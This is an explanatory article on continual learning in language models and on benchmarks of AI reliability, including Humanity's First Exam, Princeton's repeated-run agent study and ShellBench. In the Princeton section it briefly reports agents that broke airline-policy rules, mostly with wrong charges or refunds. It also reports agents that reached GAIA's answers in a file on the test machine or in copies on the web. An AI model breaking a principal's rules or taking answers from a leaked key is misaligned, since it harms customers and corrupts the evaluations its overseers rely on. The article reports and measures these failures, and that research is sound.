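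Replay needs storage and computing time, and both grow with experience. If an assistant retrained on its whole past every night, it would go through 66,795 days' worth of experience in a year instead of 365. Rehearsing only a sample takes less computing but may miss something that turns out to matter. Lin and colleagues note that current models go through many rounds of training for different purposes, which makes it hard to decide what to rehearse. Some memory is unavoidable in any case, since *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning* (2022) proved a lower limit on how much a continual learner needs.

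A late-2026 study shows that continual learning can be useful where full replay is impractical, though with much simpler models. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used five years of data from the engineering company Bosch to predict when machines would need maintenance. The factory introduced 25 product configurations over time, and the machines produced too much sensor data to store it all and retrain repeatedly. Continual learning methods reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% relative to the alternatives, which included ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. But the task stayed the same throughout, and sensor readings are much easier to learn from than conversations.

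### Weights that change while the model reads

Test-time training updates some of a model's weights during use. Google's Titans design, from December 2024, adds a small memory network to a transformer. The model turns the text it reads into pairs of keys and values, and the memory network predicts each value from its key. The worse the prediction, the more a gradient step changes the network's weights to store the pair. The Titans paper calls this prediction error surprise. The model later retrieves information by passing a query through the memory network. Old contents gradually decay, and the original training determines how quickly the network learns and forgets.

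The memory network stays the same size however much the model reads, whereas a key-value cache keeps growing. According to the overhang essay, the largest Titans model had 760 million weights and trained on 30 billion tokens. On inputs of a million tokens, fine-tuned Titans correctly answered over 90% of questions in BABILong, a test that requires combining scattered facts. But learning within one long input does not provide lasting memory. Some versions of test-time training discard their weight changes before the next input, and keeping those changes would require storing separate weights for every user.

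In a transformer, attention adapts to every new token, while the feed-forward networks never change after training. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, tries to add rates of change between these two extremes by replacing each feed-forward network with a chain of blocks that update at different rates. Each block adds up its gradients over a set number of tokens and then makes one change. If three blocks did this every 512, 4,096 and 32,768 tokens, then over a million tokens the first would change about 1,950 times, the second 244 times and the third 30 times. The fast block picks up new information quickly, and if it overwrites something old, a slower block may still hold it. Behrouz and colleagues compare these rates to brain waves of different frequencies, and they describe ways for the slower blocks to pass knowledge back to the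 faster ones.

They built a model called Hope on this principle, combining the chain of blocks with a version of Titans that can change its own update rules. The largest version trained from scratch had 1.3 billion weights and was trained on 100 billion tokens. They also added the blocks to an existing Llama model with 8 billion weights and trained it on another 15 billion tokens. One test required a model to learn to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with very little written material. With ordinary in-context learning, adding the second language ruined the model's ability to translate the first, but a version with three levels of memory recovered almost all of that ability. After fine-tuning, Hope also scored above 90% on BABILong at ten million tokens. Standard transformers were still better at recalling exact details from short texts.

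*Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) presented the approach as a way to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. But Liu told *Transformer* that it probably just makes models "forget a little bit less". The tests did not measure whether Hope could learn new skills in realistic settings. When an investor asked whether these results might be enough for continual learning, Behrouz said it was possible but doubted it.

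Hope is also small by current standards. An independent reproduction, *HOPE*, has 30.6 million weights, less than a fortieth of the original. According to its page, Google has released no official code or weights. Without a larger public version, it is hard to tell whether the method would work in a leading model.

### Where notes are enough and where they fail

Most papers test one family of methods on tasks that suit it. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Harrington and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods under the same procedure, mostly on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights. They trained each model in several stages, in a fixed order, and tested it on every stage after each one. This let them measure how much later training damaged earlier abilities and whether training on one stage helped with later ones.

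Two of the methods did not change the weights. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best, while ACE maintains a playbook of advice. Two others compressed information into small additions or temporary weight changes. The remaining four trained the weights, and SDFT and GRPO are the most informative of these. SDFT uses the model's previous version as a teacher, so that each update stays close to the model's existing knowledge. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that has the model produce several answers and trains it towards those that score above the group's average.

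In the first experiment, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, and finally to answer questions about biology. GEPA improved its finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the biology stage. The weights had not changed, but GEPA had rewritten one shared set of instructions to suit biology, and the advice on finance had stopped working. The same kind of interference can therefore occur in text as in weights. SDFT was the only method that finished at or above its starting level on all three subjects.

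The second experiment used facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. A good method should learn the new facts without disturbing those that stayed the same. GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, but only 0.24 out of 1, and its score on the unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT did worse, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. Its teacher still retained the old facts, and the resulting compromise between old and new damaged the unchanged facts too. GRPO handled the changes best among the methods that trained weights, scoring on average 1.6 points above the starting level.

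None of the eight methods was ordinary retrieval, so these results leave open whether notes can handle changed facts. A system that searched the current Wikipedia article would have had the new fact in its context. Search has problems with outdated notes, but here the source was up to date. Likewise, a harness could keep separate notes for finance and biology instead of one set of instructions.

The third experiment is better evidence for training the weights. Harrington and colleagues gave the model companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, year by year, and asked it to predict whether each company's share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. A single report gives very little indication of this, so the model had to learn a faint pattern from many examples. GEPA produced generic advice about financial analysis, and accuracy on later years fell with both GEPA and ACE. It also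 fell with GRPO, because so many of the rewards reflected chance. With SDFT, accuracy on later years rose from around 50%, which is chance level, to about 62%. This fits the idea that some lessons are too diffuse to write down, though the 62% figure is uncertain because very few later years remained to test on by the end of the sequence.

In the last experiment, agents carried out chains of actions in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and then applying it to a message. On three-step chains, a playbook raised the success rate of the larger model, Qwen-32B, from 32.4% to 46.5%, and fine-tuning raised that of Qwen-8B from zero to 40.0%. However, the fine-tuned model learned from a stronger agent's successful attempts, not from its own experience. Success rates still fell steeply as the chains grew longer, to 6.7% for the fine-tuned model at ten steps.

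Harrington and colleagues conclude that changing the prompt is not enough in most of these situations, but that no single way of training the weights works in all of them. They caution that larger models, or models that reason before answering, might behave differently. This caveat is important here because a model with 8 billion weights is much worse at writing and following notes than the leading models of late 2026.

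Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* tests stronger models, from the first half of 2026, on 301 tasks arranged in six sequences where earlier tasks should help with later ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first simply by keeping its earlier experience in its context. In Claude Code, a more elaborate harness, the same model gained just as much from experience (0.241 on the benchmark's scale), but its overall score was slightly lower and it cost $38.60 instead of $30.43. The leading entries all learned through their context, so the results cannot show what changing the weights would have added.

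### Whether researchers chose the wrong problem

In a May 2026 essay, Lampinen argues that research on continual learning spent too long on catastrophic forgetting. Much of that research trained small networks, sometimes only a few layers deep, on many tasks in sequence. Large language models go through several very different stages of training, from predicting web text to reinforcement learning. Lampinen argues that if forgetting were as severe for them, later stages would erase what earlier ones taught and the models would not work.

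Size is part of the explanation, because the gradients for different tasks overlap less in wider networks. In the café example, Saturday's step would hardly change Monday's weights. Models already trained on a lot of data also forget less than models trained from scratch, and this advantage grows with scale. Some apparent forgetting is also superficial. A network may do poorly on an old task while its inner layers still contain the information, in which case retraining only the last layer restores the ability.

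Others had already criticised the field's choice of problems. *Continual Learning* (2023) surveyed recent papers at four major conferences and found that most restricted how much old data a model could store. *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (2025) objected that many papers claimed leading results after testing only whether a network could learn to recognise new categories in successive batches. A method that does well on that test may not help an assistant learn how a particular office works.

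Lampinen considers cumulative learning still unsolved. A mathematician who has mastered hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster and may come to understand the earlier ones better. Language models have trained on vast numbers of tasks but do not get this benefit as reliably. They can often learn a new task from examples in their context, but nobody has a general method for carrying what they learned into later work.

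Context distillation is a partial answer. A developer gives a model some useful text, such as the note about the bakery, records its answers, and then trains it to give the same answers without the text. This moves the effect of the text into the weights, but a developer cannot do it for every conversation. Lampinen suggests that notes, retrieval and distillation may be enough in combination, with cost as the main obstacle, or that developers may have to remove the sharp boundary between learning in the context and learning in the weights, which is also the aim of nested learning.

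The overhang essay is more optimistic about how soon weight-based learning could arrive. It argues that models already have two superhuman forms of memory, in their weights and in their context windows, and lack only a way to transfer information from one to the other. Titans and Hope are early attempts at this, and the essay predicts that leading models will soon use their techniques. If the techniques scale up and no other major obstacle emerges, AI could advance quickly.

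A reply to the essay objects that even a suitable design might not learn to learn from the long texts that models train on. These are mostly books and documents, which seldom show someone failing at a task, receiving feedback and improving. The reply suggests that better data could solve the problem but would be expensive.

Both essays take seriously the possibility that existing techniques will be enough, but they differ over what still has to be shown. There is evidence that Titans, Hope and sparse memory fine-tuning can help a model store new information or lose less of the old. Lampinen would also want to see that learning one thing makes the next easier, and there is much less evidence for that. It is also unclear how serious a problem forgetting is. Transformer mentions some evidence that larger language models may forget more, and the 89% loss in Lin and colleagues' experiment came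 after only a thousand facts. But their model was small and learned one narrow fact at a time, which is where Lampinen would expect forgetting to be worst.

### What the laboratories have said

Anthropic has made the boldest public statements. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Neither described a method. According to the overhang essay, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, has mentioned that the company could build Titans into future Gemini models. Hassabis, though, still considered the problem unsolved in January.

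Most products store text and leave the model's weights unchanged. Google lets business customers adapt Gemini models with LoRA, but the customers have to prepare the data and start the training themselves, and the model does not learn from conversations as they happen.

The overhang essay predicts that weight-based learning will first be used commercially where many people can share the result. A developer might train one model on recent news for all its customers, or a company might pay for a private version that keeps learning from its code, documents and internal messages. A single café would be a poor candidate, because a note about the bakery costs almost nothing to store and the owner can correct it in seconds.

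## Humanity's First Exam: easy questions that must be answered right every time

A model can also fail on questions that require no memory because they contain all the information it needs. On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind published Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark for finding such failures. It consists of 544 short questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best models get 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but do considerably worse when they have to answer every version of a question correctly every time. The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions.

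### Choosing the questions

To build *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) started with elementary mistakes that people had shared on X and Reddit after new models came out. They used these and other examples to define 23 narrow skills, such as counting objects, identifying colours and obeying an instruction that forbids something. They then wrote new questions, called seeds, each testing one skill.

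A seed had to be easy to explain, and people had to be able to answer it with common sense or perception alone. It also needed "shock value", meaning that a wrong answer from a leading model would look absurd given what else the model can do. Finally, at least one of five models available in May and June 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts.

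This process produced 321 seeds, and the final benchmark has 136, covering 20 skills. Each seed has three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic, and the four prompts form a family. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 79 families have images and 57 have only text. Google DeepMind has released 112 of the prompts and keeps the other 432 private so that developers cannot train on them.

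One public question shows a neon sign with coloured letters. The model has to name the colour of the third letter in each word, in order, and the right answer is green, yellow, white, blue, blue. It must separate the words, find the third letter of each and identify its colour, and a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each model answered every prompt six times, without web search or the ability to run code. Withholding these tools keeps the harness from influencing the scores, but it also makes the test harder than some real uses. For example, a model that can run code could enlarge the neon sign before reading it.

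### From one right answer to sixteen

Kelly and colleagues report pass@1 (the success rate on a single attempt), pass@*k* (at least one of *k* answers is right) and pass^*k* (all *k* are right). *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on analytical work, traces pass@*k* to a 2021 paper on code generation and pass^*k* to τ-bench, a 2024 test of agents.

Humanity's First Exam extends both measures to families. To get credit under family pass^4, a model must answer each of the four prompts correctly four times, for a total of sixteen right answers. Under family pass@4, it gets credit if it solves the family at least once. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the two the Family Reliability Gap.

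Six answers per prompt give a steadier estimate of pass^4 than four would. The usual method is to take every possible set of *k* answers and calculate the share that contain no mistakes. *CausalDS* (2026) applied this method to ten attempts at data-science questions. If a model got five out of six answers right, 5 of the 15 possible sets of four contain no mistakes, so its estimated pass^4 on that prompt is one third.

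If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it has an 88.5% chance (0.97⁴) of answering one prompt correctly four times and a 61% chance (0.97¹⁶) of getting all sixteen answers in a family right. The top five models averaged 85.8%, far above the 61% that is the relevant comparison. The closeness to 88.5% is coincidental.

The likely reason is that their errors cluster in certain families. The table shows three invented patterns of error, all with the same average success rate, followed by the real results.

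| Pattern of errors | pass@1 | Family pass@4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random over all questions | 97% | about 100% | 61% |
| 15% of families answered correctly 80% of the time, the rest always | 97% | about 100% | 85% |
| 3% of families always wrong, the rest always right | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Top five models | 96–98% | 100% | 85.8% average |

The second pattern comes close to all three real figures, though other patterns could also fit. In a café, it might mean that an assistant always reads the price list correctly but miscounts overlapping milk cartons in one photograph out of five. This is better than random error in one respect, because the owner can learn to count the cartons by hand. But the owner couldn't tell from the 97% average that the cartons were a problem.

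Errors also cluster in longer work. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent using Anthropic's Sonnet model passed 19.3% of its individual runs on 87 tasks. If its successes had been independent, it would have passed a given task five times in a row about 0.03% of the time, but it did so on 13.8% of the tasks.

### How far apart the models are

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on family pass^4. GPT-6.2 Sol came second on single attempts with 97.3%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon came third with 96.8%. The lowest family pass^4 among the top five was 80.5%, from Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

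The Family Reliability Gap ranged from 7.6 points for GPT-6 Astra to 80.1 points. Nearly all of this variation comes from the stricter measure, since family pass@4 was at least 98.5% for all twelve models in the paper's comparison, even those that seldom got a whole family right. *CausalDS* found a similar pattern on yes-or-no questions. With five attempts, two weaker models were close to Astra on pass@*k* but far behind it on pass^*k*, while Astra's two scores were close together.

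Kelly and colleagues use the gap to ask whether models lack an ability or have it but fail to use it every time. Models seem to have the ability, judging by their high pass@4 scores, but luck contributes to those scores. A model that cannot tell whether there are four mugs or five, and picks one at random, will be right at least once in four attempts 94% of the time.

A small gap can also mean that a model fails consistently. On one group of 18 tasks in *DMAIC-Bench*, the model GLM-5.3-Flash had no gap because it failed every attempt.

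The ranking is also imprecise because the test has only 136 families. A score of 85.8% has a margin of error of up to about six points either way, so a lead of two or three points over the next model is weak evidence that the higher-scoring model is better.

### Mistakes in seeing

Kelly and colleagues classified 73% of the wrong answers as errors of visual perception. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounting objects for 23%.

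The 73% partly reflects the test's make-up, since 316 of the 544 prompts (58%) include an image. Allowing for this, image prompts still produced wrong answers at least 1.95 times as often as text prompts. The remaining 27% of errors had some other cause.

Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with visual errors than with errors in text and symbols, perhaps because visual errors arise before the reasoning starts. The model first converts the picture into vectors, and its written reasoning depends on them. If the vectors do not clearly record which letter is blue, further reasoning starts from the same poor information. With a sum or a list of instructions, the model can reread the exact text and find its mistake.

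Results from ARC-AGI-3 also point to a weakness in perception rather than a general weakness in spatial reasoning. With the provider adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra had a perfect score on the benchmark's games, which depend heavily on shapes and positions. The model receives each grid cell by cell, so it does not have to work out the layout from a photograph.

### Why a strong model gets easy questions wrong

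Kaggle, the Google-owned competition site that hosts the benchmark, calls the results "jagged intelligence". In mathematics, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems, according to OpenAI. The models also have different strengths and weaknesses. Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in ARC-AGI-3's standard harness but trailed it by 19 points on family pass^4.

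Weak perception explains many of the errors but not, by itself, why a model reads the same sign correctly one day and wrongly the next. Converting an image into vectors normally involves no chance, so the model gets the same information each time. The variation comes from sampling, the partly random choice of each token, as Rojas (2026) notes in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*.

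The two causes probably work together. Suppose a blurred picture gives a model an 80% chance of answering "four", which is correct, and a 20% chance of answering "five". With sampling, the model will be right four times in a row only 41% of the time. Always choosing the likelier answer would make the model perfectly consistent on this picture, but it would also make it consistently wrong on any picture where the wrong answer was likelier. It also wouldn't help with a variant whose wording or layout changed which answer was likelier.

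Another explanation is that developers focus training on hard problems with checkable answers, especially in mathematics and programming, where software can reward a model automatically. The number of mugs in a picture is also easy to check, so if training is the cause, developers must have worked less on such questions, perhaps because few benchmarks tested them.

Kelly and colleagues similarly argue that these failures are a by-product of how researchers evaluate models. Their results show that ordinary scores hide the failures, but not that evaluation causes them. If it does, scores should rise quickly now that developers have a public leaderboard to compete on. Improvement on the private questions would be better evidence, because developers cannot train on those directly.

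SimpleBench, a multiple-choice text test of everyday reasoning and trick questions, was designed so that people without special training would beat the best models. Nine people averaged 83.7%. The project's website said they outperformed every model tested, including a version of Claude Fable that scored 81.9%, but it has since crossed out that statement.

Even with better vision, the models would still perform unevenly across subjects. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of general capability.

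### How reliable people are on the same questions

Kelly and colleagues chose seed questions that a model had already got wrong and that would make its failure look absurd. This is a reasonable way to find weak points, but it means the benchmark cannot show how often models get everyday questions wrong. The same models would probably do better on an ordinary mix of easy questions.

The benchmark has a human baseline. Four people answered each seed independently, and Kelly and colleagues kept only seeds that at least three of them got right. Faisal reports that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. Since each kept seed had at most one wrong answer, one of the four raters must have been wrong on about 37% of the seeds.

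The best models were more accurate than the raters on a single attempt, even though the way questions were selected favoured people. Discarding questions that two or more raters missed raised the human average, and discarding those that no model missed made the test harder for models. The two averages are not exactly comparable, because the models also answered variants of the questions. The human baseline still supports the claim that most people can solve these questions, but it gives no reason to expect people to answer them correctly every time.

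Some of the raters' errors may have been careless ones that a second look would correct, but people also repeat mistakes. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), 70 people answered everyday questions, such as where Chicago is in relation to someone who was facing it and then turned right. They later retook the questions they had got wrong, and their second answers were moderately consistent with their first.

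On some other visual tasks, people hardly ever fail. In *RoTA-Bench* (2026), 20 students with no practice rotated a three-dimensional object until it matched a target view, and they succeeded in all 400 runs. However, they could see the result of each rotation and correct it, whereas someone counting mugs gives only one answer.

The human average of 90.8% is a pass@1 score for the seeds alone, so it is not comparable to the models' 85.8% on family pass^4. A fair comparison would require people to answer all four prompts in a family four times each, with enough time between attempts to forget their earlier answers.

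## The Princeton tests of agents run repeatedly on the same task

Humanity's First Exam tests single answers. An agent may take dozens of actions to finish one task, so two runs that start out identical have many more chances to diverge. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University measured this divergence in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task in two benchmarks, then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, failing tools and changed data formats. The models were released between March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) and May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash).

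### Four dimensions of reliability

GAIA is a set of questions that are simple for people but require an agent to search the web, run code or read files. In τ-bench, an agent handles bookings and refunds for a simulated airline customer and has to follow company rules. Rabanser and colleagues used 165 GAIA questions but only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, because the other 24 contained errors such as wrong answer keys.

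The Princeton researchers took their idea of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where good average performance is not enough to get a system approved. Their idea of reliability has four dimensions.

| Dimension | What it covers | How the study tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same result, actions and cost when a task is repeated | Five identical runs |
| Robustness | Accuracy when conditions change | Reworded requests, failing tools, changed formats |
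| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success | The agent rates its own answer from 0 to 100 |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | GPT-4o reads the record of each run |

To test sensitivity to wording, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each request in five ways that a real user might type it, with abbreviations, typos and missing punctuation. The format changes were also superficial, such as changing the field "flight_number" to "flightNumber" or 14:00 to 2:00 PM. The robustness score is the agent's accuracy under the changed conditions divided by its ordinary accuracy, capped at 1.

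The predictability score is 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. If an agent is 90% confident, the squared gap is 0.01 when it succeeds and 0.81 when it fails.

The overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% could still have a high average.

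### The formula for outcome consistency

The most important part of the consistency score is whether the agent gets the same result each time:

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

Here *p* is the share of runs on a task that succeed.

| Share of runs that succeed | Score for the task |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 |

An agent that always fails a task therefore counts as perfectly consistent on it. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku answered 12.9% of questions correctly, but its outcome consistency of 0.84 tied for the highest in the study, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA. The researchers intended this, since a company can keep an agent away from tasks it always fails, but cannot plan around tasks it fails only sometimes. The consistency score is still easy to misread when accuracy isn't reported with it.

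The score also runs a little high. Five runs cannot split evenly, so the lowest possible score for a task is 0.04, and an agent that succeeded by coin toss on every task would average 0.2. A more intuitive figure is the chance that two runs of the same task end differently. With five runs per task, that is 0.625 × (1 − score). GPT-5.5 scored 0.60 on GAIA, so two of its runs on the same question ended differently 25% of the time. It scored 0.829 in Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which gives 11%.

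An early version of the paper used a faulty formula that scored a task 0 for consistency unless all five runs succeeded or all five failed. Under the corrected formula, four successes out of five score 0.36, so figures from the early version understate the agents' consistency.

### Similar actions in a different order

The consistency score also covers the agent's path to its result. Suppose an agent draws up the café's rota twice:

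- Run 1: search, open, search, open, write
- Run 2: search, search, open, open, write

Rabanser and colleagues compare two such runs in two ways. First, they compare the mix of actions, ignoring order, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with nothing in common. Both runs contain two searches, two openings and one writing step, so the divergence is 0 and the similarity is 1. Second, they compare the order of actions by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer sequence. These runs differ by two replacements out of five actions, so the similarity is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

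All 15 models scored higher on the mix than on the order, by 0.09 to 0.19 on average across the two benchmarks. The researchers call this a "what but not when" pattern and see it as a weakness in planning. But part of the gap comes from the measures themselves. If run 2 had differed from run 1 only in having a second writing step in place of its last opening, the mix would score about 0.95 and the order only 0.80. There is good evidence that agents vary the order of their steps, but the size of the gap is a poor measure of how badly they plan.

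Cost also varies between runs. GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 for consistent use of resources on GAIA, which means the standard deviation of measures such as cost and time was about half their average.

### Accuracy and reliability over two years

The table shows six of the 15 models, with scores from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* averaged over both benchmarks.

| Model | Released | Accuracy | Reliability | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness |
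|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 62.2% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 46.7% | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 79.1% | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 71.1% | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 |

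Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Gains in accuracy and reliability are hard to compare, because a model that fails five tasks out of six already has a reliability of 0.69 and has little room to improve. The separate scores for predictability and consistency are more informative. From Claude 3 Haiku to Gemini 3.5 Flash, predictability nearly doubled, accounting for about four fifths of the rise in reliability, while consistency rose by only 0.05.

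OpenAI's models show the problem most clearly. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, accuracy on GAIA almost doubled, from 33.2% to 62.8%, while outcome consistency rose only from 0.58 to 0.60. Google did better, with GAIA accuracy rising from 52.5% to 79.2% and outcome consistency from 0.73 to 0.84 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The paper's description of an industry-wide plateau therefore seems too strong for outcome consistency. Princeton reports that Claude Opus 4.7, the newest Anthropic model in the study, was no more reliable on GAIA than its predecessor.

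The fault test was mild, which makes the robustness scores less reassuring than they look. The software made 20% of tool calls fail, then itself retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery, so only about 2% of calls failed for good. The agents coped less well with reworded requests. On GAIA, the scores for rewording ranged from 0.66 to 1.00, with GPT-5.2 at 0.73 and GPT-5.5 at 0.91. These scores compare averages, so they wouldn't show a change if the new wording made an agent fail some tasks and pass as many others that it had failed before.

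On safety, Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* records at least one broken rule in 64% of cases, compared with 6% for GPT-5.5. The most common violation across the models was a wrong charge or refund.

Before the final version, the researchers also found that agents could sometimes reach GAIA's answers, in a file on the test machine or on websites that host copies. They removed the answers from the file and blocked the common sites. These leaks distort consistency as well as accuracy, since an agent may find the answers on one run and not on the next.

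### ShellBench: newer models on everyday tasks

Models have improved a good deal since May 2026. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in November 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on 100 tasks based on real requests to personal assistants. In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant that every guest can reach, afford and eat at, using files that include an outdated listing and a booking at the wrong branch.

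Each model attempted each task three times at three effort levels in five harnesses. One model could not run in one of the harnesses, which left 59 combinations and 53,100 runs. On average, 44.4% of attempts passed. At least one of three attempts passed in 61.2% of cases, and all three passed in 28.2%. GPT-6 Astra, the most successful model, passed 62.5% of its attempts. At least one of its three attempts passed in 75.1% of cases, and all three passed in 48.8%.

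| Attempts that passed, out of three | All models | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Two | 15.6% | 14.8% |
| One | 17.4% | 11.5% |
| None | 38.8% | 24.9% |

Astra's three attempts gave mixed results about a quarter of the time. Pairs of attempts at the same task disagreed 17.5% of the time, between GPT-5.5's 11% on τ-bench and 25% on GAIA. The tasks and grading are too different to show whether models have become more consistent, but inconsistency is clearly still a problem.

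Some of the variation comes from the grading. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion, and for 90 of the tasks GPT-6.1 Sol is the judge. In 531 attempts at the restaurant task, agents chose the right venue 522 times but passed only 152 times, mostly because they did not name the files they had relied on. When Koc and colleagues had the judge grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail.

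The choice of harness mattered much less than in ARC-AGI-3. Average pass rates ranged from 42.9% to 45.2% across the harnesses and from 18.8% to 62.5% across the models. Typical runs took only one to three minutes, so there was probably little information for a harness to lose.

ShellBench's averages hardly show the inconsistency, since a combination's pass rate typically varied by only about two points between attempts. In *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate web pages, GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two runs, but 17.3% of the tasks changed from pass to fail or the reverse. In *AgentLens* (2026), a mid-range coding model's overall score barely changed over five runs, although it passed only 15 of 32 test cases every time and failed one every time, while the other 16 varied. Stronger models doing more structured work are more consistent. Gemini 3.8 Flash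 averaged 85.5% on the customer-database tasks in *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) and passed 78.2% of them in all three runs.

### Why identical runs diverge

Sampling is the most familiar cause of differences between runs. A model gives every possible next token a score. The software divides the scores by a number called the temperature, converts them into probabilities, and picks a token at random according to those probabilities. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be picked. At zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models do not let users change it.

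Even at a temperature of zero, results can differ because computers round numbers as they add them. Suppose a machine keeps four digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000, it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. A provider's chips process many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of the additions. The same request may therefore produce slightly different token scores when the server is busy. This hardly ever matters when one token is far ahead, but if two are almost tied, rounding can determine which one the model writes, and everything after it may then be different.

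An agent's environment also adds variation between runs. Web pages can change between GAIA runs. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer and may answer the same question in different words.

A user's choice of words has a similar effect, because it changes the tokens the model starts from. But rewording did not reduce GPT-5.5's accuracy on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline's tools leave few ways to carry out a request, so a slight misreading does little harm. On GAIA, a slight misreading can lead the agent to run a different web search.

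### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models mostly fail in the same way each time or in different ways. They used a standard division from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely the answers scatter around that average. Suppose the café needs 10 cartons of milk. An agent that always orders 12 has a bias of 2 and no variance. An agent that orders 8 half the time and 12 the other half has no bias and a variance of 4. Both have an average squared error of 4. If an agent orders 10 half the time and 14 the other half, its bias² and variance are both 4, so variance makes up 50% of its average squared error. Hägele and colleagues call this share error-incoherence.

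The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on science questions, general knowledge, coding and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. Across these tests, errors varied more on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. In the multiple-choice and coding tests, this means variance made up a larger share of the error.

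Long reasoning usually means a hard question, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had a higher variance share than the shorter half, although accuracy was similar. This does not prove that length causes the inconsistency, since a model that is already going wrong may write more. Telling models to reason longer improved their accuracy and, for all but Sonnet 4, slightly reduced the variance share.

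Among the Qwen3 models tested, which had up to 32 billion weights, variance made up a smaller share of the larger models' error on easy questions. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. The larger models still made fewer errors overall, but bias fell faster than variance as size increased.

A higher variance share is therefore not always a bad sign. For a task that an agent either passes or fails, with success counted as 1, the division becomes

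1 − *p* = (1 − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

and the variance share works out as exactly *p*. An agent that always fails has a share of 0, and one that succeeds 80% of the time has a share of 80%. The study's coding measure works this way for each software test, so a model that starts to pass tests it used to fail every time will look more incoherent. The comparison at similar accuracy is better evidence that long runs are less consistent.

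### When a different path does no harm

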